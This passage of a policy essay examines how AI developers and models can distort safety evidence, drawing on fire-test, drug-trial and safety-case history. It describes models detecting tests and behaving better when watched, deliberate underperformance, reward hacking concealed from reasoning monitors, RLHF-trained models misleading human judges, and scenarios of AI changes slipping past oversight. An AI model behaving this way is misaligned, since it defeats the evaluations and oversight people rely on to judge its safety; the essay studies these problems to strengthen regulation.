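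An earlier panel, Reynobond 160 PE, did well in British fire tests in 1997. It had a different core and different coatings, and the laboratory's report said the results applied only to the specimens tested. In 2006 Arconic commissioned tests of another panel, Reynobond 33 PE, and an Arconic manager later said the good results had given him confidence in the 55 PE. That July, the company's British sales representative warned senior colleagues by email that it had been giving customers certificates for the wrong products, to see whether that would keep them happy. Arconic had also tested the 55 PE itself, in France in late 2004. The inquiry found that those results showed clearly how the panel would react to fire, and that Arconic knew very well it could not rely on the results for the other panels.

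The problem with the insulation behind the panels was in the test rig. A Celotex product had failed the test it needed for use on buildings above 18 metres. According to the trade magazine Building, Celotex renamed the product in 2014, added fire-resisting magnesium oxide boards to the rig and narrowed the gaps between the panels, and the insulation passed. Inside Housing reported in *Grenfell insulation tested with extra fire resisting materials expert report says* that an expert witness found the boards, 6 millimetres thick, between the temperature recorders. After the fire, Celotex withdrew the test and admitted that the report had not correctly described the system tested. Kingspan (2020), a competitor, told the inquiry that it had found "important process shortcomings" in its handling of three large fire tests. It added that only a limited amount of its insulation was on the tower, and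 that it learned this only after the fire.

An AI developer can make similar substitutions more easily, because it can alter a model in an afternoon and customers can't see the difference. It can rely on tests of an older model, as Arconic relied on tests of the 160 PE. It can also test the model with safeguards that some customers won't have, as Celotex tested its insulation behind extra boards.

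Gallagher of the Midas Project, which tracks AI companies' safety policies, describes a disputed case at Google. On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The update scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had run further evaluations and that these had shown the update was safe to release. Seven days after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with separate documentation, and Gallagher infers that the new Deep Think had been running on that model. The further evaluations may have been thorough, but Gallagher could report only a spokesperson's assurance about them.

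An authority can prevent the crudest substitutions, such as testing one model and releasing another, with little effort. The developer files a digital fingerprint of the model with each test result, and the authority checks that the released model has the same fingerprint. The fingerprint doesn't cover the instructions, tools and filters around the model, so the developer has to list those as well. The authority must also decide in advance which changes require new tests, so that the developer doesn't make that decision itself.

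### Moving the threshold

A developer that sets its own threshold can choose one that its model will meet, or decide after a bad result that the threshold does not apply. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. According to Gallagher, it released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later, although that model had lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI said the threshold did not apply because this was a coding model. Its later Grok 4.1 Thinking lied 49% of the time, just under the limit.

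A result so close to the limit is weak evidence of whether the model's true lying rate is above or below it. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model that really lied 51% of the time would score below 50% about a quarter of the time, and a company that ran the test five times would have a 78% chance of at least one pass. Gallagher does not suggest that xAI did this. But with a hard limit and a noisy test, a reviewer needs to know how many times the company ran the test.

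The scope of a threshold can matter as much as its level. OpenAI classed its GPT-5.3-Codex model, released in February 2026, as having high capability in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that under the company's own framework this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only if a model could also act independently over long periods. It said it had no robust way to evaluate that ability. On OpenAI's reading, then, the safeguards depend on a finding that the company cannot yet reliably make. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, thought the wording was clear, but no independent body could settle the dispute before release. An authority could settle such disputes before release if it approved the threshold and its scope before anyone had seen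 a result.

### Leaving results out

Medicine has the best measurements of selective reporting, because American drug companies must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of every later-phase trial, while journals publish only some of them. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008) compared the two records for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients. The FDA had judged 38 trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 went unpublished, 11 were published in a way that conveyed a positive result, and 3 were published as the FDA saw them. A doctor who read the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the FDA had judged 51% positive. The published trials also made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full set did.

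The study could not show how much of this was due to the companies and how much to journal editors. Some of the distortion was in the articles themselves. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, which extended the set to 105 trials, found ten negative trials that were published as positive because their authors left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped the main outcome for a secondary one. Readers could not have discovered this from the articles alone.

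Reporting later improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) updated the 2008 study with 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals had reported 47% of the negative trials accurately, up from 11% for the older drugs, and had exaggerated the drugs' effect half as much. The sample was small, but it covers a period when journals began requiring trials to be registered and Congress made companies report results publicly.

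The FDA had the results of all 74 trials, so the selection misled doctors and patients rather than the FDA. An authority for frontier AI would currently be in the doctors' position. It could read what a developer chose to put into its safety report, but it would have no list of the tests the developer had run.

### Training until the evidence looks right

A developer can also change the model until the evidence looks right. Much of this is ordinary safety work. If tests show that M helps burglars, engineers should train M to stop. This becomes a problem when a developer uses the same measure to train the model and to prove that the training worked.

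Singh and colleagues measured how much training on Chatbot Arena data raises a model's score on ArenaHard, a set of questions resembling those on Chatbot Arena. When they increased the share of Arena data in the training mixture from zero to 70%, the win rate against a standard opponent rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited gains on other tasks. In a safety case, the equivalent would be a model that refuses the harmful requests in a well-known test but answers many of the same requests when they are worded differently.

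Training can also damage evidence that reviewers use to understand why a model acted as it did. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers search that text for signs of bad conduct, such as reward hacking. In reward hacking, a model earns a good score through a shortcut, for example by making a program pass its checks without working. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally applied a penalty for such shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

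The model had not become more honest. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's safety report, according to which signs of hacking in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. If the number of hacks rose by that much, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Silent hacks would have risen from 11 to 46, and openly discussed ones would have fallen from 89 to 80. A reviewer who counted only the hacks the model admitted would have recorded a fall of about 10%, even though the total had risen by 26%.

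This was a small run, and Google used no part of it in a product. But the penalty probably caused the change, because in a comparable Google run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as a reason Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Other developers could make the same mistake without noticing, or could notice and be pleased with the result. They could also get a weaker version of the effect without any penalty, by training several variants and releasing the one whose reasoning looked cleanest.

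A reviewer can ask the developer to list every measure that influenced training or the choice of variant, and then give those measures little weight as evidence. The developer then has to reserve some of the measures it trusts most, even though those are the ones it would most like to train on. It could get around the rule by training on a close copy of a reserved test, so reviewers would need to see the training data or write some tests of their own.

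### Models that recognise tests

Even without such training, a model may behave differently because it has detected that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* includes examples of an experimental model reasoning about whether it is in a test or in training and how its answer will count. In one, the instructions forbade the model to use code. It reasoned about whether anyone would find out if it used code, concluded that someone would, and obeyed. OpenAI's page about the work shows the model's reasoning on an impossible programming task, including speculation about what hidden checks might run after it submitted its answer.

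The model in the first example followed its instructions, and a reviewer who saw only the result would count that in its favour. But its reasoning suggests that it might have acted differently if it had expected no one to check. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise. Tests will show a misbehaviour rate of 1%, when the rate outside tests is 10%. Running more tests will make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

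Tests of ability can also be spoiled if the model recognizes them. A model with the goal of being released, or one that has learned that high scores on dangerous tasks lead to restrictions, could fail on purpose. In Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks includes a section on test awareness and deliberate underperformance. A developer can look for signs of both in the model's reasoning, if the model writes that reasoning down. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was very good at controlling what appeared in its reasoning, and that outsiders didn't know this when Google released the model because the relevant test did not yet exist.

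Training the model to stop mentioning tests could easily leave it recognising them without saying so, as happened with the shortcuts. It is safer to make tests more like real use, for instance by building them from real tasks, and to compare the results with how the model behaves after a limited release. Realistic tests cost more to build, and reviewers need a new type once developers or their models have learned to recognise the old one.

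### Registering tests in advance

If a developer has to file its test plan before testing starts, it cannot choose the tests, the number of attempts or the threshold after seeing the results. A useful plan would specify the model version, the exercises, the tools and the number of attempts. It would also specify when testing stops, which score counts as dangerous and what happens after a borderline result.

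The European fire test used on the Grenfell panels limits retesting. The laboratory tests at least three specimens and averages the results. If the average misses the standard, the laboratory may test two more, discard the highest and lowest results, and average the remaining three. The manufacturer therefore gets only one retest and cannot drop the worst result without also dropping the best.

The strongest evidence for registration comes from heart medicine. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, none of which had been registered in advance, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, all of which had been registered in advance, 2 (8%) did.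 Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If researchers had been free to present that measure as the main one, up to 14 of the 25 trials (56%) would have looked positive, almost the same share as before 2000.

Kaplan and Irvin checked some other explanations. About as many trials used a placebo before 2000 as after, and links with industry, which were very common in the later trials, should have pushed results the other way. But approvals of new heart drugs had been falling since about 1998, so researchers may also have had weaker treatments to test. A before-and-after comparison can't fully separate that from the effect of registration.

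Other fields give less encouraging results. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new cancer drugs were as likely to favour the drug as unregistered ones. *Preregistration in practice* found that preregistered psychology studies reported positive results no less often than other studies, although the preregistered studies were larger. One reason may be that researchers can register a plan and then depart from it if nobody compares the plan with the report. *From case-control averages to validated subgroups* cites an audit that found major discrepancies from the original protocols in about 70% of psychiatric studies.

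A stricter version, the registered report, has a journal review the plan and agree to publish before the results exist. According to *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, such reports tend to contain fewer positive findings. The paper also describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics and rated the registered reports much higher for rigour. Researchers who choose this format may be more careful to begin with. Still, the format requires somebody with power over the outcome to examine the plan while it can still change, and an AI authority would need the same feature.

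A developer can defeat registration by secretly running the test first and registering it only after seeing the result. The cancer study suggests that its finding may reflect a milder version of this, in which companies registered trials early when they expected good results. Running a trial secretly is hard in medicine because it takes years and needs many hospital patients, but an AI developer can put a model through 200 exercises overnight. Registration will therefore probably achieve less in AI than it did in heart medicine unless the authority fixes the plan before the final model exists and draws the exercises at random afterwards.

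If the developer plans its tests early, better ones may appear before the model is finished. The authority can therefore treat the plan as a minimum and let the developer add tests, as long as the safety case shows which ones were added later.

### Filing every result

A duty to file every result counters repeated testing. If the authority knows that a developer ran a test ten times, it can hold each run to a stricter standard. Limiting the chance of a wrong pass to 0.5% per run brings the chance of at least one wrong pass in ten runs back to about 5%. Singh and colleagues recommend such a duty for Chatbot Arena, with every score published permanently, including those of private variants, and a public limit on variants, for example three at a time. The antidepressant trials show that a duty to file can give an authority the full record while the public version remains misleading.

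The burden would be heavier than in medicine, because engineers test a model many times a day during training and most of the results matter only to them. If the authority asks for everything, the reviewer will have too many files to read, but if it asks only for "safety tests", the developer will be tempted to label a run with unfavourable results as debugging. A workable rule might require one line, in a standard form, for every run of a listed dangerous-capability test on any model version above a certain size.

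Such a rule also discourages testing, because a team that suspects a bad result can avoid filing it by not running the test. The authority then faces the problem described in the disclosure models, that a missing result could have an innocent explanation. It can reduce this problem by making some tests compulsory, so that a missing result counts against the developer.

Somebody must also check that the file is complete. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to have access to a company's training processes, its staff, and its records of how it allocates computing power. Tests of a large model leave traces in those records, so an auditor could pick a week at random and ask what each large job was for. A developer could still hide a small test inside a bigger job, but more engineers would have to know about it.

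### Tests that the reviewer keeps secret

A developer can't rehearse a secret test or train a model on its questions. A reviewer who has such a test can compare the model's score on it with the model's score on public tests of the same skill. If the model refuses 98% of harmful requests in a public set but only 70% in an equally hard secret set, its training probably followed the public set too closely.

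It is difficult to keep the questions secret, because the reviewer has to send them to the model, which usually runs on the developer's computers. Singh and colleagues note that companies serving their own models on Chatbot Arena receive every prompt that visitors send to those models. A reviewer who tests M through the company's ordinary service would likewise reveal the questions to the company on the first day. The reviewer could instead run M on machines that the reviewer controls, which worries companies that fear theft, or the company could stop recording the prompts and let someone verify that it has done so.

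A developer can also game a test without seeing the questions. If it can submit one variant of a model after another and learn each time whether it passed, it can select one that passed by luck. The reviewer should therefore limit submissions and change the questions between them. Experts need time to write each new set, and few people can write good questions about subjects such as advanced hacking, some of whom work for the developers.

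A secret test may also contain mistakes, such as a wrong answer key, and the developer cannot find out that this is why its model failed. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors, without undue influence over the conclusions. With secret tests, a reviewer could release the questions after their last use, or let an outside expert check disputed ones. Releasing questions early to be fair to one applicant gives developers more material to train on and makes the next test more expensive to produce.

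### Outside elicitation

Fresh test questions don't help much if the tester makes little effort to get the model to answer them well. When a developer claims that a model can't do something, the authority needs testers who want the model to succeed. They need many attempts, good tools and a version of the model without its usual refusals, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. They may also need to retrain the model, if customers or thieves could do so.

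Developers can weaken outside testing while appearing to welcome it. Brundage and colleagues observe that companies can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use confidential information. A company might give testers access only five days before launch, or keep them from testing the skill that worries it most. Its safety case could then truthfully state that independent experts had tested the model and found nothing alarming. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own metrics and criteria and to adjust the scope as problems emerge. An authority could also refuse to count any outside test that didn't give testers a minimum period and level of access.

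The largest cost is from delay. At M's expected sales of $250 million a month, two extra weeks of testing would cost the company about $125 million, far more than the testers' wages. The company could avoid most of that loss by letting testers in while it is still finishing the model, as long as they repeat the important tests on the final version. Wider access also creates a security risk, because criminals would most want to steal a version without refusals.

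Outside testers also know the model less well than the engineers who built it, so they may fail where the engineers would have succeeded, which lends false support to the safety case. The developer should therefore give them its best prompts and tools, and the authority should use the highest score that anyone obtained. But this rule gives the developer a reason to withhold its best methods. A back-check, in which a second party repeats some of the measurements, would catch careless testers but not a developer that withheld methods.

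The authority could change the testers' incentives by paying them for results. Suppose it offered outside testers $100,000 for each exercise they got M to solve among the 40 hardest. It would pay at most $4 million, less than a hundredth of the $500 million in sales that the company would lose if launch were delayed by two months. Testers would have a reason to cheat, for example by giving the model a hint. But they would have to hand over their full records, and the authority could replay each solution on a clean copy of M. Checking a claimed success this way is far easier than checking a developer's claim that nobody could have succeeded.

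## Writing the argument for the reviewer

A developer can report every test result accurately and still mislead the authority in how it argues from them. The developer chooses all the definitions, assumptions and wording that connect the results to the conclusion.

### Fitting true statements to the reader

Suppose outside testers have found that M solves 35 of the 40 hardest hacking exercises when given a hundred attempts at each. The company can no longer claim that M will not enable an unskilled person to break into a hospital's network. It could add safeguards, or it could change the claim to "M gives novices no significant help in attacking well-defended hospital networks" and support it with a real experiment in which thirty office workers had M for an afternoon and none broke into a fully updated network. Nothing in the new case is false, but "significant" has no number attached, "novices"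 leaves out a teenager who has spent two years on hacking forums, and "well-defended" leaves out every hospital that runs old software. A busy reviewer may think the new claim means the same as the old one.

A developer that has applied before also knows what the authority has accepted. Suppose the authority accepted an earlier model even though it raised novices' success rate by 10 percentage points. M raises the rate by 9 points, so the company writes that M stays within a level the authority has already accepted. That is true, but the earlier model had 5,000 users and M will have ten million. The company can also reuse last year's description of its server security, which is still accurate about the servers. Last year's model could not keep notes from one conversation to the next, so the description doesn't mention that M does. A reviewer who recognises the passage will probably read it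 quickly.

Safety engineers often draw a case as a tree, with boxes for claims and arrows down to the evidence. The drawing helps readers who check each arrow, but it also reassures readers who don't. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) gives an example from a European case for letting aircraft fly closer together vertically. One box contained the claim that there was enough direct evidence for the validity of the flight-crew training design. Four boxes supported it, but three of them stated only that somebody had specified various parts of the training. In AI, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points to a published framework in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument to explain why that evidence would support it.

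Some applicants knowingly tailor their wording to reviewers, as internal messages about Boeing's 737 MAX later suggested. Ordinary drafting can have the same effect. If engineers and lawyers revise a case after every round of questions until reviewers have no more, they have tailored it to the reviewers, whether or not they have made the model safer.

### Leveson's objection and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people look for evidence that fits the goal they have been given and read ambiguous evidence in its favour. An engineer told to show that a system is safe will look for signs of safety. The same engineer would search elsewhere, and read the same test log differently, if told to show that the system is unsafe. Leveson would rather have engineers look for the ways a system can cause harm.

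She also prefers a prescribed process. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a post to an email list of safety engineers, she argued that a company following a prescribed process does not choose what to tell the regulator, so there is no room for confirmation bias. This is too strong, because people can carry out a prescribed analysis half-heartedly, but the requirement would stop a company from leaving the analysis out.

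Defenders of safety cases answered Leveson on the same list. White, who had written several safety cases, accepted in *Fwd: Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014) that a writer starts out intending to argue for safety, but replied that a writer can only claim what the evidence supports. That answers the worry about writers who stretch their evidence, but it doesn't help with evidence that nobody looked for. In the same discussion, Peter Ladkin said that companies present the same cases for the same equipment in civil aviation and under safety-case regimes, and that he saw no systematic bias in how the assessors worked. Leveson's objection, however, is mainly about the writers.

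*Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* (2011, revised 2014) is the fullest reply. Wilkinson, who helped develop the offshore oil safety regimes in Britain and Australia, agrees with Leveson about confirmation bias and says this is why both regimes require the regulator to challenge each case rigorously. He adds that fixed rules have a similar weakness, since they too assume that whoever follows them will be safe. He also disputes her unsourced claim that offshore oil and other industries with safety cases had much higher accident rates. His main evidence is a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that the British regulations had improved how companies identify hazards. It also found that some companies had never before examined their operations so systematically. But Vectra reviewed perceived benefits, and Wilkinson concedes that it is hard to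 prove that a safety case prevented an accident.

Leveson also answered the point about regulators, writing in a second post that February that review will not solve the problem when the methods of analysis are inadequate. Her objection is stronger for AI than for oil. A regulator who challenges the case for a drilling platform can ask for established calculations of fire and blast, but one who asks whether M's testers tried hard enough has no established calculation to settle the question. For the same reason, officials could not yet prescribe a complete process for AI and rely on that instead.

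The two sides are closer to agreeing about confirmation bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of safety cases, such as the idea that companies only ever write them at the end of development, but call the risk of confirmation bias a credible concern. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, goes further, writing that researchers have shown that a case free of the bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce. One modest remedy, recommended in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), is for the writers to also ask why the system may be unsafe. Even sincere writers may raise only the doubts they know how to answer, so the authority needs somebody else to ask as well.

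### Fallacies that careful readers miss

Faulty reasoning is common in safety cases and hard to spot. Two members of Greenwell's team separately read three industrial safety cases and marked every faulty step they found. In the air traffic case's nine pages of diagrams, one reader marked 15 faults and the other 18. They found 29 different faults in total, with only four in common. All four were of one type, in which the reasons given do not support the claim, and nearly every fault of that type came from a single inference that the diagrams repeated. Each of the 13 faults of other types was found by only one reader. A third reader would very likely have found more.

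Greenwell and colleagues used this exercise and five existing lists to compile a checklist of 33 fallacies, in eight categories, for engineers without training in logic. Tim Kelly, a British safety engineer, later drew up a shorter list of traps. Three of the 33 fallacies would be easy to commit in the case for M.

- Arguing from ignorance means supporting a claim by citing the lack of evidence against it. M's company might write that it knows of no other way to use M against a hospital. The step is sound only if the company also describes a thorough search that found none, so the reviewer should ask who searched, for how long and with which tools.
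- Fallacious composition means inferring that a whole is safe because its parts are, without considering how they interact. Both readers found it in a plan for European airspace, which argued from the safety of each region and ignored aircraft passing from one to the next. M's company might show that M refuses to write attack code and that its browsing tool opens only public pages. Together they might still let a customer find a published attack and have M "debug" it for a hospital's software.
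- Equivocation means using one word in two senses. The company's study might define an unskilled person as somebody who has never written a program, while readers of the top claim take the phrase to cover anyone who isn't a professional hacker. The study then appears to cover a group it never tested.

The checklist does not fully cover gaming, because Greenwell and colleagues assumed that safety cases contain no wilful deception and left out the fallacies that depend on it. They also left out wishful thinking, because they thought nobody would write down "we want this to be true" as a reason. A reviewer can use the list to find a bad step, but not to tell whether the writer knew it was bad. Developers can also use the published list to find and remove faults before review. Often that will improve the case, but a company can remove an ambiguous word without doing the missing testing that the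 word concealed.

### An outside reading of Google DeepMind's case

Google DeepMind gave outsiders an unusual chance to try this on a real AI model. In 2025 its researchers published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. They reasoned that a model would need both stealth at the level of the most capable humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning that it knows and can use facts about itself and its surroundings. Gemini did poorly on tests of both. Since lacking either one would be enough to prevent such harm, the argument seemed to have a safety margin.

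For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026), six reviewers each spent about a day a week on this case for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. Google clarified the top claim beforehand and could comment on a draft, but the reviewers otherwise worked from public documents. They allege no gaming. They praise the case for its clear structure, thoughtful and openly released tests, and frankness about its weak points, and they attribute its gaps to the state of the field. They could not tell whether Google had relied on the case when it deployed the model or had meant it as research. They judged it as if a deployment depended on it, a harsher standard than a research paper normally has to meet.

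Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts. The team then checked the argument step by step, modelled the system in use, worked out routes to severe harm, weighed the test results and wrote three counter-cases. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield, one of the paper's authors, helped develop. Some of the faults they list are departures from that method's format, which discourages either/or arguments, for example, but others matter in any format.

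First, the case never defines "severe harm", and another Google paper leaves the exact threshold to society. The reviewers needed a definition to judge the claim, so they defined severe harm as a single incident causing more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. The top claim was also broader than the argument. It stated that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, but the argument covered only harm caused by scheming. Google appears to have chosen the broad wording deliberately, on the assumption that human oversight would stop the harm however it arose.

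The argument therefore depends mostly on oversight. Google reasoned that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The diagram labels the evidence for this as threat modelling and examples. Barrett and colleagues found neither in the paper, only a short passage asserting that oversight had historically been enough to stop all but the most skilled humans from sabotaging or taking over the company.

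They offered two counter-examples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012 a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases a single change got through ordinary controls without anyone at the company needing stealth.

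Only CrowdStrike meets the reviewers' definition, because Knight Capital's loss was below their $1 billion threshold. Both incidents were also accidents, and Google could reply that its premise was about people who mean harm. But controls that miss an honest mistake would probably miss a deliberate copy of it, and a model trying to do damage could write such a copy without exceptional stealth. The model might well be caught, but only after the computers had crashed.

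The test results looked stronger than they were. Google ran eleven tests of situational awareness, but nine of them depended on whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. If a model with the ability failed any one distinct test half the time, it would fail eleven in a row about once in 2,000 tries, but three in a row once in eight. The reviewers thought two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support. They concluded that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini could not reliably do these particular tasks, and only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use.

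The tests examined the model largely on its own, which was part of the difficulty. The reviewers drew up an eleven-part model of how a company would actually use it, in which the language model was just one part alongside others such as memory, tools, monitors and human approvers. A tool that describes the language model's surroundings to it, for instance, supplies some of the awareness it did not show in the tests. Feakins and colleagues make a related complaint about AI safety cases in general. They write that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it did not crash in tests.

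The published material contained no hazard log, no risk targets and no detailed account of who would use the model or what oversight they would work under. "Internal deployment" could have meant deployment within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which had about 185,000 employees. An outsider cannot tell whether the missing documents are confidential or were never written. An authority could find out by asking, and Barrett and colleagues suggest that a reviewer in close contact with the developer might have sent the case back early and requested them. Reviewers, especially the more experienced ones, had raised many of the main doubts on first reading.

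### When a language model writes the case

Developers can have their own models draft safety cases, which may make weak arguments harder to detect. Companies train language models partly to produce answers that people rate highly. If raters cannot always tell convincing wrong answers from right ones, this training rewards both.

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this in 2024, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. People had between three and ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. Training on human approval made the models better at convincing the judges but not better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and by about 18 on programming problems. Without being asked to mislead, the trained models picked or invented supporting evidence and wrote faulty programs that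 passed the checks people were likely to run. However, the models were small by current standards, and a reviewer of a safety case has weeks rather than minutes.

Later experiments used stronger models and deliberate persuasion. In 2025 Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and paid human persuaders try to steer people towards right or wrong answers in a quiz. The model was more persuasive in both directions, even though the humans earned bonuses for succeeding. That year Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested how well 19 models persuaded nearly 77,000 people in Britain on political questions. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their statements less accurate. Barrett and colleagues reported in 2026 that models in one of Google's stealth tests swayed people's decisions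 at work between 35% and 56% of the time without detection.

None of these experiments used safety cases or professional reviewers, who know the subject and can demand the underlying data. But a developer could use methods that the experimenters did not. It could generate a hundred versions of a case overnight, all citing the same true results, and have a second model trained on the authority's past decisions pick the version most likely to pass. If the versions differ only in wording, the selection adds nothing but persuasiveness, though the developer might regard it as ordinary editing.

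An authority could require the developer to keep its drafts and to disclose any tool that predicts the authority's decisions. Banning AI from the drafting would be hard to enforce, and it would prevent developers from using models to search for gaps in an argument, which models can do as readily as they can hide them. A more promising response is to give the reviewer an equally capable model that argues against the developer's case. In another 2024 experiment, by Akbir Khan and colleagues, two models argued for opposite answers about a text that the human judges could not read in full. The judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate. The judges could see which quotations were genuine, so they were in roughly the same position as a reviewer who can check the evidence. However, each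 question had one known right answer, which is seldom true of the questions in a safety case.

### Making somebody argue the other side

The least demanding rule would require the developer to list the defeaters it knows about. Google did this voluntarily. Ten of the twenty defeaters in the review's list had already appeared in Google's paper, so its readers could learn a good deal about where the case might fail. But Google left them unresolved, without estimating the risks or explaining why they were acceptable, and still concluded that the case would hold in the near future. Barrett and colleagues hold that a finished safety case should have no open defeaters. A reviewer who applied that standard mechanically would penalise developers for their candour, as would one who refused approval because of Anthropic's caveat about elicitation.

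The authority can correct for this by treating a doubt more severely if the developer knew of it and left it out. Suppose answering a listed doubt delays a launch by two weeks, and the reviewer would discover an unlisted one 40% of the time. Leaving the doubt out then shortens the expected delay unless its discovery would delay the launch by more than five weeks. The authority must also show that the developer knew, which is easier if staff have to record their doubts as they work.

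A funded counter-case goes further, because the people who write it have no stake in whether the safety case is accepted. Barrett and colleagues wrote three, which criticize Google's reliance on its tests, its reliance on human oversight, and the lack of evidence about how the company manages its models and staff. They aimed to show that Google's case did not justify its conclusion, not that Gemini was unsafe. That would be enough for an authority to refuse approval if it starts by assuming that a system is dangerous.

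At $25,000 a month for each person, four person-months would cost only $100,000. As with outside testing, delaying the launch would cost far more. Even if six people working full-time could finish the work in about three weeks, a launch that waited for them would cost M's company nearly $170 million in sales, so they too would need to start before the model was finished.

Counter-case authors can also game their task. If the authority pays them only when it refuses an application, they will exaggerate. If it pays them a flat fee, they may recycle objections that fit every model. The review makes one such objection, that testing a system from the outside can't demonstrate the failure rates of around one in a billion that safety engineers ask of the most critical systems. The objection may well be right, but an authority that upheld it would have to refuse every frontier model whose case rests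 on such tests. The authority should settle this question once, in published rules, and pay counter-case authors for application-specific objections that it upholds.

Feakins and colleagues are wary of a similar idea, a "risk case" reviewed alongside the safety case. They point out that the British Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, whose inventors had meant them to replace safety cases. The ministry's decision is weak evidence against a second document by a different author, but the idea has little practical record.

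Reviewers can also work out how the system might cause harm before they read the developer's analysis. Otherwise they are likely to adopt the developer's categories and look for faults only inside them. Barrett and colleagues produced one scenario in which a Google engineer gives an AI coding assistant access to important settings. The assistant proposes a change that passes the automatic checks, a colleague approves it, and a normal rise in traffic then brings down cloud services used by airlines and hospitals. The assistant needs neither stealth nor situational awareness for this. The authority would learn from the scenario that it needed a second safety case before giving the model access to those settings, although Google could fairly answer that its argument concerned scheming and that this is an accident.

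Rotating reviewers makes it harder for a developer to write for one person's tastes. The air traffic exercise suggests that a new reader is also likely to notice different faults. But a newcomer has to learn the system from the developer's documents, and may miss a change that a returning reviewer would catch, such as M now keeping notes between conversations. An authority could keep one reviewer from the previous application and choose another at random after the developer has filed. Neither should rely on the wording of earlier cases. Greenwell and colleagues advise readers to check that an argument following an accepted pattern fits the new system and leaves no evidence out.

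### Attackers who can read the case

Some critics doubt that safety cases suit AI, because they have mostly been used to prevent accidents. Feakins and colleagues note that engineers have historically kept safety cases separate from security cases, which deal with deliberate attack, and that attempts to use the method for security have run into practical difficulties. Unlike an accidental fault, an attacker looks for the weakest point. Suppose one wording in 100,000 gets past M's safeguards. Ordinary customers will rarely use it, so the failure rate in normal use will look very low. An attacker can have a program try wordings until one works, then use it every time and sell it to others. A scheming model would pose a similar problem from inside the system, since it could deliberately fail the tests its safety case depends on.

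Supporters of safety cases can reply that the argument for requiring them doesn't depend wholly on their record in other industries. A company that must show low risk before it can sell has a reason to pay for safety research, and its competitors face the same delay. Supporters can also adapt the method. M's company could state which attackers the case covers, with what skills, money and time, and report how people with those resources fared when they tried to break in. The case would lapse after a few months or when somebody published a new attack technique. Fixed rules would need similar updates, and attackers can read fixed rules as well as safety cases.

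These replies make a safety case against attackers conceivable, but they don't show that anybody can write a good one. They also create a conflict over publication, because a detailed public case helps both outside critics and attackers. Barrett and colleagues would let developers withhold sensitive details, provided the developers say that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers. A developer could use the same permission to hide its weakest step from the public, so the authority should see everything withheld from the public and decide for itself which details must stay secret for security.

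## Safety cases treated as paperwork

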